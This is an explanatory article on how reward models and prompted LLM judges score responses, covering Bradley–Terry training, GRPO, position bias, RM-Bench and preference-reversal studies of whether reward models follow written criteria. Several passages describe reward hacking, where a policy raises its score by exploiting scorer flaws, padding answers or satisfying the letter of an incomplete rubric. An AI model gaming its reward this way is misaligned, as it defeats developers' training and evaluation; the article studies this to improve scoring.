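# Instructable reward models and LLM judges: why ordinary reward models do not follow judging instructions, and the attempts to make them

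## How a reward model and a prompted judge score a response

A language model in training writes far more text than people could grade by hand, so developers leave most of the grading to other models, mainly reward models and large language model (LLM) judges. A reward model is a neural network trained on past comparisons to give any response a score. Developers use the scores to train another language model or to pick the best of several responses. An LLM judge is a general-purpose model with no special training for grading. It reads a prompt with instructions on how to judge, then one or more responses, and writes a verdict.

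A reward model's standard of judgement is stored in its weights and stays static once training ends, as Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) point out in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*. A prompted judge takes its standard from the prompt, so a user can change it by writing a sentence, but the judge costs more to run and has biases of its own. These limitations have led to interest in steerable (or instructable) reward models, whose preferences change with text or examples in their input.

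The policy is the language model being trained, whose responses need scores. A criterion, which several papers call a principle, is a written standard for judging a response, such as "prefer the shorter answer". A rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights, for judging one response.

### From preference pairs to a single number

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set out the method that most later reward models follow. About 40 contractors ranked responses to 33,000 prompts, with four to nine responses per prompt. Each ranking gave a set of preference pairs, where a pair is two responses to the same prompt with a label on the better one. A ranking of nine responses gave 36 pairs.

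The network itself starts out as an ordinary language model. Such a model turns text into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and a final layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next word. The InstructGPT team took that final layer off and trained the model to output one number instead. In the notation of Hong and colleagues, the score is

r(x, y) = wᵀ h(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the response, h the last hidden state and w a set of weights that training has to find. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual implementation: h comes from the last token (word fragment) of the response, by which point the network has processed the whole text. This is a scalar reward model. It makes one pass over the text and returns one number, with no written reasoning. Some papers call it a discriminative or a classifier reward model.

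Labellers supply choices and the network supplies scores, so training needs a formula that connects them. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a hidden strength p, and that response 1 beats response 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as eʳ turns this into

P(1 beats 2) = eʳ¹ / (eʳ¹ + eʳ²) = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training then looks for the weights that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs,

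loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse).

The loss is 0.69 when both responses in a pair get the same score, 0.13 when the better response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Training therefore adjusts the scores most for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Adding 5 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 3.2 means nothing without another score to compare it with. The InstructGPT team set the zero point by shifting the scores so that example answers written by the labellers averaged 0.

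### How the score trains a policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT subtracts a penalty from the score, β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), which grows as the policy π drifts away from π₀, the model it started as. It does this because the score is only a proxy for quality. In reward hacking, a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scorer, without getting better.

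*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gave an eight-billion-parameter reward model three short answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which names quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false answer raised its score to 4.66. A policy trained against this model would receive more reward for adding the clause than for correcting the physics.

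Many recent systems do the update with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a whole group of responses to one prompt, and the method reinforces those that score above the group's average. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the quantity that decides how strongly to push response i, its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

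Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. GRPO is popular partly because it takes fewer resources than older methods. It uses the group average in place of their critic, a second network about as large as the policy.

Because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores, scores of 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.06 produce the same four advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 6. If those small differences are noise, GRPO amplifies the noise and trains on it. When a scorer gives every response in the group the same score, say 8 out of 10, the policy has nothing to learn from.

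### Criteria in, verdict out

An LLM judge needs a prompt but no preference data of its own. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote a prompt that many others have copied. They instruct the model to act as an impartial judge of two answers to a user's question, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model must first give a short explanation, then a verdict in a fixed format (A, B or a tie) that a program can extract. To change the standard, one edits the list of criteria. GPT-4 with this kind of prompt agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

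The explanation is optional, but it can make the judge more accurate. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It did so in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, 6 when the prompt had it reason step by step, and 3 when it had a reference solution.

A judge can grade one response alone (pointwise), compare two (pairwise), or rank a whole group in one call (listwise). Pairwise judging catches subtle differences that pointwise judging can miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. Pointwise judging scales better, but its grades are more likely to shift when the judge model changes.

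The best-known weakness of prompted judges is position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of deliberately similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 kept its verdict 65.0% of the time and Claude-v1 only 23.8%, and most errors favoured the first answer. Newer models still show position bias, but not always towards the first answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected 908 of Claude-Haiku-4.5's comparisons. It picked whichever answer came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such comparisons and a much weaker preference for one position. Because the direction of the bias depends on the model, no fixed correction works for every judge. The usual remedy is to ask twice with the order reversed and count a win only when the two verdicts agree, which doubles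 the number of calls.

Position bias also affects pointwise and listwise judging. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that judges grading a single response against a rubric prefer score options at certain positions in the list. Some prefer the first option and some the last. Among the listwise methods in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), asking directly for a ranked list produced the most position bias, and having the judge compare responses in pairs before ranking them produced the least.

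The most telling measurements for training come from Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* Their harder test uses six answers from the same model, which is close to what a judge faces in GRPO. Even GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro failed to hold consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, partly because a judge with no firm standard weighs different things from one pair to the next. When judges wrote their own rubric first, disagreement between the two orders of showing a pair fell by 16.1%, and contradictions across the whole set of answers (A over B, B over C, C over A) fell by 11.0%. Human judgments are not a gold standard either, since annotators were inconsistent on about a third of pairs in the complex tasks.

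A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so the order of the responses cannot bias it. Its rankings also cannot contradict each other, because it ranks responses by a single number. They can still be wrong, but the errors are consistent.

A generative reward model falls between the two. It is trained to score, like a scalar model, but it writes text, usually reasoning, before giving a score or ranking. According to the RLHF textbook, generative models trail existing reward models on the standard tests. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that they typically outperform scalar models on some reasoning tasks when both start from the same base model, though they score more slowly. Both findings can be true, since a scalar model trained on better data can beat a generative one.

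### Why ordinary training gives no reason to obey

*The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) notes that labellers generally get detailed instructions on which styles or values to prioritise. The reward model's training data omit those instructions and contain only triples of a prompt, a better response and a worse response. InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness first when they made the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, but the reward model's input had no place to specify this change in criterion.

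Now suppose labellers differ among themselves. Response A is accurate but long, and response B is short but contains a mistake. Of the labellers, 70% judge by accuracy and choose A, and 30% judge by brevity and choose B. Write d for the score gap r_A − r_B. The average loss on this pair is

L(d) = −0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d).

Its slope is σ(d) − 0.7, which is zero when σ(d) = 0.7, so the best-fitting gap is d = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The model ends up with a mild preference for A that neither group shares, since the accuracy group is sure of A and the brevity group is sure of B.

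Disagreement on this scale is realistic. Two labellers drawn at random would agree on that pair 58% of the time, while InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time across all their comparisons. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites rates around 65% from other work. Differences in labellers' criteria could explain much of the disagreement, but the figures don't prove it, because carelessness and close calls also explain some.

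*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses the general case, in which labels depend on "hidden context". This is anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as who the labeller was or which criterion applied. The paper proves that a flexible enough reward model, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. This rule scores each response by its average probability of beating the alternatives, and ignores how much the outcome matters to each labeller. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income families. Leaving it out benefits them slightly but deprives poorer students of information they need to judge whether they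 can afford college.

Their real example is Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which combines comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. A single reward model trained on both blends the two criteria, with no way to select one or the other.

If a user adds a criterion c, such as "prefer brevity", to the input, the score becomes r(x, c, y). Training never varied c, so a model that follows the criterion and one that ignores it can have exactly the same training loss. The extra words do alter the hidden state, so the scores will probably change. But if the scores for A and B change by the same amount, A keeps its lead of 0.85. To put B ahead, the criterion has to raise B's score relative to A's by more than 0.85, which no training example required it to do.

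A reward model might still partly follow a judging criterion pasted into the prompt. Ordinary prompts often contain instructions, such as "answer in one sentence" or "use only the text below", and labellers presumably mark down responses that break them. The reward model therefore gets some practice at checking a response against a demand in the prompt, and it might treat the criterion as one more demand. Experiments are needed to show how closely it follows the criterion.

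### Fifty per cent, exactly

The cleanest experiment uses preference reversals, where changing the criterion changes which of two responses is better. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write a dataset of more than 20,000 paired examples of this kind. In one example, the task is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The essay with verified nutritional and historical facts is better under one criterion, and the essay that considers the economic impact on the food industry is better under the other.

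A scorer that ignores the criterion returns the same gap r_A − r_B under both criteria, so it picks the same response both times. Since the right answer is A under one criterion and B under the other, it gets one of the two judgments right on every pair (a tie counts as half). Its accuracy on a balanced test is exactly 50%, however well it scores overall quality. Random guessing also averages 50%, but it gets both judgments right on a quarter of the pairs, while the scorer never does. Counting only the pairs with both judgments right therefore distinguishes the two.

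The test set must be balanced between items where the stated criterion agrees with the general preference and items where it disagrees. If they agree in 80% of the items, a scorer that ignores the criterion and follows the general preference gets 80%. Pitis and colleagues raise this problem with the one earlier dataset of its kind, where the preference under a given context mostly matched the preference without one.

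They also show where a written criterion can help. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two responses and Δ̂ the model's estimate of it. The user has criterion c in mind and the model assumes criterion ĉ. Then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term on the right is the error from applying the correct criterion badly, and the second is the error from using the wrong criterion. Stating the correct criterion can remove the second term if the model applies it.

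### Four candidate causes

At least four features of an ordinary reward model's training might explain why it fails to follow a criterion, and each would require a different fix.

| Candidate cause | Cure, if this is the cause | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| No varying criteria in the training data | Pairs whose label flips with the stated criterion | A model with such data still disregards criteria |
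| Pooled labellers | Keep labels apart by person or by criterion | Labels from one consistent source bring no more obedience |
| No place for a criterion in the input | A fixed slot beside prompt and response | The slot alone changes nothing |
| Loss of the text output | Let the model write before it scores | A model that outputs a bare number obeys anyway |

The causes overlap but are distinct. Pooling means that labellers used different criteria and nobody recorded them. If every labeller had judged by accuracy, there would be no pooling, but there would still be no reason to expect the model to follow the instruction "prefer brevity". *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) describes the standard input format as the prompt, the response and markers for beginning and end. A user can paste a criterion into the prompt, but then it looks like part of the question.

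Losing text output may make a reward model worse at following instructions, because the base model learned to follow them by writing words, and the scoring layer replaces the part that writes them. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* cites a consistent finding that reward models transfer better to new tasks if their training keeps a word-prediction loss on the preferred responses alongside the ranking loss. This is suggestive at most, since transfer between tasks is little evidence of whether a model will reverse a preference on request.

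### RM-Bench

Several of the designs that follow were tested on RM-Bench, the source of the Schrödinger example. It has prompts in four domains: chat (129 in the dataset statistics, though the accompanying text says 183), safety (441), maths (529) and code (228). Each prompt comes with a right response and a wrong one. Outside safety, GPT-4o wrote both, so a scorer cannot pick the right response just by recognising which model is stronger. In chat, the wrong response contains a planted factual error. In maths and code, it is a failed attempt, identified automatically using reference answers and unit tests.

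Each response then comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Pairing each of the three right versions with each of the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right response has the more elaborate style in "easy" comparisons, the same style as the wrong one in "normal" comparisons, and the less elaborate style in "hard" comparisons. A scorer that based its scores only on how elaborate the style was would get 100% on easy, about 50% on normal and 0% on hard.

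The best reward model of 2024 on this test, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy, 74.7% on normal and 46.6% on hard, for an average of 70.1%. Its hard accuracy was only 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so style was pulling it towards the wrong answer. These scores are now out of date, but the three settings remain useful because an average of 70% can hide such a large drop from easy to hard.

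Liu and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's score on the benchmark predicts how well a policy performs after training against that model. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin, with only four reward models in the comparison. RM-Bench in its standard form also states no judging criteria, so a reward model could get the highest score even if it ignored every instruction about how to judge. The results are evidence of accuracy and resistance to style, but a reversal test is needed to show whether a model follows instructions.

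### What doing both jobs demands

To replace both the reward model and the judge, a scorer has to follow criteria that were not in its training data. It must at least score above 50% on balanced reversals, but the more important test is whether it can do so on kinds of criteria absent from that data.

Its scores also have to be comparable and repeatable. GRPO compares the scores of responses in a group, so a 7 must mean the same thing for each of them. The same input should get the same score each time, and harmless changes to the input should have little effect on it. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward model suitable for a setting if disturbances such as typos or a change of format do not lower its average confidence in the right response by more than a chosen margin. The paper argues that accuracy on clean test sets can hide such failures.

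The scorer has to use little compute because training calls it for every response the policy generates, and writing a page of reasoning takes far more compute than a single forward pass.

Finally, an instructable reward model has to keep scoring accurately while a policy is trained against it. A test set is fixed, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new responses and shifts towards whatever scores well. Written criteria help because a user who spots the policy padding its answers can add a line against padding. But they also allow a new form of reward hacking, in which the policy can follow the letter of an incomplete rubric and raise its score without improving its answers.

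## Ordinary reward models given a written criterion: the preference-reversal tests

Ordinary reward models usually apply a written criterion they were never trained on when both responses are good and the criterion decides between them. They do so far less often when the criterion favours the response they would normally score lower. Both findings come from Pitis and colleagues, whose preference-reversal data were the first open test in which the right answer depended strongly on the criterion.

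### Building pairs that reverse

Pitis and colleagues built the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) dataset from the prompts in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, keeping the 42,000 that had no explicitly correct answer. For each prompt, they gave GPT-4 Turbo six categories of criteria from a list of 40, which ranged from factual accuracy to humour, and asked it to write two specific criteria and two responses, one for each criterion. They told it not to use direct opposites, such as conciseness and detail. They then prompted it again to criticise the results and reject weak ones. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompts in common.

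In the pineapple-pizza example, the response that is better when the criterion is nutritional and historical facts mentions vitamin C, manganese and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. The response that is better when the criterion is economic impact covers sales, menus and supply chains. Both are reasonable openings for the essay.

Every pair also has a version in which a short scenario replaces the criterion. In one pineapple scenario, a student is writing for a nutrition class, and in the other, for a national business studies competition. The scenario must imply the criterion without stating it, so the scorer has to infer what the student needs before judging.

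Pitis and colleagues labelled 100 examples of each version themselves, without seeing the existing labels, and agreed with 97% of the criteria labels and 95% of the scenario labels. The check was small and done by the people who made the data, but the high agreement is plausible because they deliberately made the right answer easy to see once the criterion is known. A high score on RPR is therefore only a modest achievement, and a low score suggests that a model has trouble following a criterion even in easy cases.

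### From chance to 87%

The main comparison includes two ordinary scalar reward models, UltraRM (13 billion parameters) and Mistral RM (7 billion). Mistral RM's prompt included the criterion in an instruction to continue the conversation so as to get the highest score from a reasonable evaluator applying it. This made the criterion look like another requirement for the writer of the response.

The comparison also includes prompted judges, which rated each response separately against the criterion without writing any reasoning first. GPT-4 Turbo had to give a whole number from 1 to 10, with ties broken at random, which probably reduced its accuracy somewhat. The Llama 3 judges had an advantage here because their score was an average of all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each.

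| Model | Type | No criterion | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | Scalar | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | Scalar | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | Generative | 50.3% | 79.9% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Judge | 49.4% | 85.0% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, no instruction training | Judge | 49.6% | 72.6% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Judge | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
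| GPT-4 Turbo | Judge | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

Without a criterion, every model scores near chance, as the design requires. The figures are not exactly 50%, probably because the test uses only one criterion from each pair. With a criterion, both scalar models reach about 87%, ahead of Llama 3 8B Instruct and not far behind GPT-4 Turbo, so at least some reward models can use a criterion.

The percentages somewhat overstate how often the models follow the criterion, because a scorer that ignores it would still get 50%. Suppose a scorer follows the criterion on a fraction f of the pairs and ignores it on the rest. Its accuracy is then f + (1 − f)/2, so f = 2 × accuracy − 1. Under this assumption, UltraRM follows the criterion on 75% of pairs, Mistral RM on 73% and GPT-4 Turbo on 80%. When a scenario replaces the criterion, Mistral RM's figure falls from 73% to 50%.

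Instruction training seems to matter more than size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama without it does worse than the 8-billion-parameter Llama with it.

Surprisingly, Prometheus 2, a generative model built to judge responses by a written criterion, did worse on RPR than two scalar models that had no such training. It was trained on 300,000 examples with criteria, which GPT-4 helped to write, and it writes feedback before choosing between two responses. Part of the reason may be that its usual input includes a reference answer, which RPR doesn't have. On Preference Bench, a test set from the same family as its training data, Prometheus 2 scores 95.1% with the criterion and 95.0% without it, which suggests a better explanation. If the better response in the training data is nearly always better in general, a model can learn to pick it without using the criterion.

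### Told to prefer the worse answer

Pitis and colleagues then tested a negative criterion, which favors bad responses over good ones. They wrote in the prompt that the user is looking for bad examples, that the response should be of low quality, and that "You should give poor responses higher ratings." They added this criterion to 1,000 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and to Preference Bench. They measured agreement with the original labels, so lower scores are better.

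A model that fully followed the reversed criterion would reverse all its verdicts. UltraRM agrees with the Chatbot Arena labels 77.1% of the time without a criterion, so a full reversal would lower its agreement to 22.9%. Its agreement fell to 71.9%, a drop of 5.2 points out of a possible 54.2, or about 10% of a full reversal.

| Model | Chatbot Arena, no criterion | Chatbot Arena, negative criterion | Share of full reversal | Share of full reversal, Preference Bench |
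|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 77.1% | 71.9% | 10% | 54% |
| Mistral RM | 77.6% | 64.8% | 23% | 49% |
| Prometheus 2 | 70.6% | 61.8% | 21% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 72.7% | 69.8% | 6% | 2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8% | 35.2% | 77% | 73% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 39.3% | 74% | 77% |

The large judges mostly follow the written criterion, but the small models mostly don't. Whether a model outputs text or a scalar score doesn't explain the difference. Llama 3 8B Instruct is a prompted language model, like GPT-4 Turbo, yet it followed the criterion less often than either scalar reward model, even though it scored 85% on RPR.

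Pitis and colleagues also tried a nonsense criterion, which describes a game in which the response should make no sense and the rating should be random and unrelated to the response. The ideal agreement with the original labels is therefore 50%. UltraRM's agreement was 71.8% on Chatbot Arena and 59.7% on Preference Bench, Mistral RM's was 66.7% and 80.8%, and GPT-4 Turbo's was 49.8% and 49.3%.

This is the weaker of the two tests. Its instructions conflict, since a judge that rewards nonsensical responses is not rating at random. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 28.9% on Preference Bench, so it seems to have followed the first half of the criterion. GPT-4 Turbo's near-perfect figures may also be partly due to the random tie-breaking, because a judge that gave every response the same rating would score 50%.

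### Matching a topic or changing the standard

The models may be matching topics, which would explain the gap between the two kinds of test. The winning response in an RPR pair tends to contain what the criterion names. For example, the essay that wins on economic impact is full of words like "profitable" and "sales". A model can pick the winner by rewarding overlap between the criterion and the response, but the negative criterion gives it no overlap to reward.

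Another explanation is that the models add the criterion to their usual standard instead of replacing that standard with it. The verdict would then change only if the criterion favors one response by more than the usual standard favors the other. Both responses in an RPR pair are good, so the usual standard separates them only slightly, and a criterion with a modest effect can reverse the verdict. In Chatbot Arena, one response is often plainly worse, and the same effect is too small to reverse the verdict.

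Separating the two requires criteria that name ordinary good qualities but go against the model's default. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on a benchmark with human-written criteria for text, images, video and audio. They recorded which response each judge preferred without a criterion, then split the items by whether the correct answer under the criterion agreed with that preference. When it disagreed, accuracy was 26.3 points lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 points lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A criterion that opposes the default therefore lowers accuracy even when it gives the judge a topic to match.

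Part of that drop may come from how the items were sorted. Items that a judge gets wrong without a criterion may be hard ones, and some stay hard when a criterion is given. The additive account also fits UltraRM's results poorly. UltraRM went more than half of the way to a full reversal on Preference Bench but only a tenth of the way on Chatbot Arena. Its default preferences agree with the labels more often on Preference Bench (88.8%), so they should be harder to overturn there. Topic matching can't explain that result either, since it gives no reason for verdicts to reverse at all. The evidence supports only the claim that a model's default preferences keep influencing its verdicts after the prompt specifies another standard.

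### Misreading the context or misjudging within it

The error bound in the previous section dealt with a user who has one definite criterion in mind. Pitis and colleagues prove a more general version for a prompt that could have come from many kinds of user. Let p(z|x) be the true probability that a user who writes prompt x has context z in mind, and p̂(z|x) the model's estimate of it. Let Δ_z be the true difference in value between two responses in context z, and Δ̂_z the model's estimate. The overall difference Δ is the average of Δ_z, weighted by p. Then

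|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z|x) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z|x) − p̂(z|x)|.

The proof starts from Δ − Δ̂ = Σ pΔ_z − Σ p̂Δ̂_z. Adding and subtracting Σ pΔ̂_z splits this error into Σ p(Δ_z − Δ̂_z) and Σ (p − p̂)Δ̂_z, and the triangle inequality then gives the bound. The first sum is the error from judging badly in a known context, and the second is the error from guessing the context badly.

Suppose 70% of users want accuracy and 30% want brevity. The accurate response is better by 2 for the accuracy group and worse by 2 for the brevity group, so Δ = 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. The model estimates that 90% want accuracy and that the brevity group's difference is −1, so its estimate of Δ is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7, which is too high by 0.9. Misjudging the brevity group's difference adds 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 to the error, and misjudging the sizes of the groups adds 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.6.

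The split between errors in guessing the context and errors in judging the responses depends on how specific the context is. With no context, there is nothing to guess, so all the error comes from judging. If the context is as specific as "the preferred response is this one", judging is trivial, but finding the right context is as hard as writing the best answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes.

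Their results fit the judging half of that. GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.1% with a specific criterion, 74.8% with a scenario and 73.8% with a general profile of the user. (For the profile test, GPT-4 Turbo had itself labelled the RPR test pairs from the point of view of five invented users. It did worse at recovering its own labels than Llama 3 70B Instruct, probably because it had reasoned about the two responses side by side when labelling and had to give bare ratings in the test.)

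Having to guess the criterion can lower a reward model's accuracy substantially. Nobody knows what criteria Chatbot Arena voters had in mind, so GPT-4 wrote a likely one for each comparison. When GPT-4 saw only the prompt and the two responses, its criterion raised UltraRM's accuracy only from 77.1% to 78.7%. Accuracy rose to 85.8% when GPT-4 also saw which response the voter had chosen, but that figure is inflated because a criterion written with knowledge of the choice can reveal it.

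The inequality is only an upper bound, and errors in the two parts can cancel, so a better guess at the context doesn't guarantee a better verdict. The inequality also assumes that the right way to combine different users' values is to average them, whereas ordinary reward model training combines them by Borda count, as explained in the previous section.

### A scalar model that follows the criterion

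Pitis and colleagues then trained Mistral RM further on reversals to make a context-aware reward model, or CARM. CARM has the same architecture, prompt template and single-number output as Mistral RM, and differs only in its additional training on about 34,000 examples: 10,167 with RPR criteria, 10,167 with RPR scenarios and 13,333 ordinary comparisons from UltraFeedback with generic contexts such as "Overall quality" or "N/A". The training took about eight hours on a single A100 graphics card.

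Training used only one of the two criteria for each RPR pair, picked at random. One is enough because either response could be the winner, depending on the criterion. General quality therefore does not predict the label across the dataset, and the model can reduce its training loss only by using the criterion.

CARM scored 98.5% on RPR Criteria and 96.2% on RPR Scenarios, above GPT-4 Turbo on both. Its agreement with Chatbot Arena labels when given no criterion barely changed, from 77.6% before the extra training to 77.2% after.

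GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training and test sets of RPR, so the 98.5% score is weak evidence of performance on criteria that people would write. Multifaceted Bench, which CARM was not trained on, is a better check. It pairs responses written to the same question under different system prompts (standing instructions to the model). The runs with other training data help show what made the difference.

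| Further training of Mistral RM | RPR Criteria | RPR Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| 40,000 examples from Prometheus 2's family of data | 90.8% | 79.8% | 64.1% |
| 40,000 examples: a third of them from that family, a third from Multifaceted Bench's family, a third UltraFeedback | 93.1% | 86.1% | 84.7%* |
| 34,000 examples: RPR and UltraFeedback (CARM) | 98.5%* | 96.2%* | 78.7% |

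An asterisk marks a test that shares its source with some of the training data. The most useful row is for the model trained only on Prometheus-style data. All 40,000 of its training examples included criteria, but the criteria seldom changed the label, and the model got worse on Multifaceted Bench. CARM gained almost 11 points on the same benchmark with fewer examples. To learn to follow criteria, a model needs examples whose labels depend on the criterion, not just examples that include one.

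The recipe also worked on a much smaller model. A 2-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma went from 76.1% to 96.8% on RPR Criteria, but only from 59.7% to 68.1% on Multifaceted Bench.

CARM's results on the adversarial criteria are mixed. Under the nonsense criterion, its agreement with the original labels is 53.5% on Chatbot Arena and 54.2% on Preference Bench, close to the ideal. Under the negative criterion, agreement falls to 29.3% on Preference Bench, slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo, but only to 51.8% on Chatbot Arena, a little less than half of the way to a full reversal. CARM therefore still agreed with the human voters on Chatbot Arena slightly more often than not when the prompt told it to prefer poor answers. The RPR criteria all describe qualities a reasonable person might want in a response, so training on them taught the model to weigh good qualities differently but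 only partly taught it to prefer bad ones.

### The scalar output is not the barrier

Losing the text output, one of the four candidate causes in the previous section, cannot fully explain why reward models don't follow criteria, because CARM reached 98.5% without a text output.

Omni-Reward supports this with a newer model and with labels from people. Jin and colleagues trained a scalar reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss on about 248,000 general preference pairs and 69,000 pairs with a written criterion. To make the latter, GPT-4o wrote a criterion that supported one response or the other in an existing pair, and three other models checked it. The criterion goes into a system message, which gives it a place of its own in the input. They then trained the same model without the criterion pairs. On the text portion of their benchmark, leaving out ties, the results were:

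- 74.0% for the original language model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, as a prompted judge
- 62.3% for the scalar model trained on general preferences alone
- 85.8% for the scalar model trained on both kinds of pair

The best judge in the comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 88.3%. Ordinary reward training seems to have reduced the model's ability to follow a criterion, and the criterion pairs more than restored it. The complete dataset is also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those pairs. But the general data already included 50,000 text pairs, so a shortage of text is unlikely to explain a gap of 23 points. Because the benchmark is not a balanced reversal test, the model trained on general preferences may have scored 62.3% without following any criteria.

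Size and base model still matter. The larger judges followed the negative criterion on Chatbot Arena without special training, which CARM failed to do even after being trained for it. None of these studies trained a 70-billion-parameter scalar model on reversals, so the limits of scoring with a single number at that scale remain unknown.

### The same tests on newer models

All the models that Pitis and colleagues tested are now at least two years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. For scalar models, the closest to a recent repeat is *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which tested 24 reward models and judges. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in clearly different styles, then wrote a prompt for each response that made it the best choice. One task asks for a definition of armed robbery. A terse, formal response goes with a request for a precise legal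 definition, and a casual, wordy one goes with a request for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

This amounts to a four-way reversal test. Each response is the right answer once, so a scorer that ignored the differences between the prompts would get 50% of the comparisons right and pick the best of the four responses 25% of the time. The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, got 70.0% of the comparisons right and picked the best response about 49% of the time. Its 2024 predecessor, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, got 64.7% and 42.1%. By the same arithmetic as before, the best model followed the prompt on about 40% of pairs.

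That is well below UltraRM's 75% on RPR, but the tests differ too much to conclude that reward models got worse. RMGAP's prompts often imply the wanted style through a situation, as RPR's scenarios do, and the responses differ more in style than in subject matter, so a reward model that matches topics has less to go on. Reward models also have strong default preferences about style, as RM-Bench showed.

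Scalar models again did better than small judges. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 58.2% when it ranked all four responses together and 43.8% when it rated them one at a time. The second figure is below chance because the benchmark counts a tie as an error. It got 66.8% when Zhou and Li used its token probabilities as the score, so much of its error came from turning a judgement into a rating.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a different difficulty, a criterion buried in irrelevant text. Two Skywork scalar models and four LLM judges received a written profile of a user, with about 200 statements of the user's values and four of their style preferences. For example, one question is whether to believe in God, and one of the value statements says that God is not important in the user's life. With the whole profile, the best model picked the right response less than 75% of the time.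 With only the relevant lines, the best accuracy was over 99%.

The 99% is partly due to selection, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 got right when it saw the relevant lines, but the drop to 75% is real. In terms of the error bound, the models could judge once they had the right context but often failed to find it.

The same study also tested the six models without a profile, and all of them favoured secular answers while most favoured long ones. When one response matched only the user's values and the other matched only the user's preferred style, all six leaned towards the one with the right style, and Skywork's Qwen-based model leaned the most. The prompt in that test didn't rank values and style, so this preference didn't violate an instruction, but it does show that the models give style more weight when the user doesn't specify a priority.

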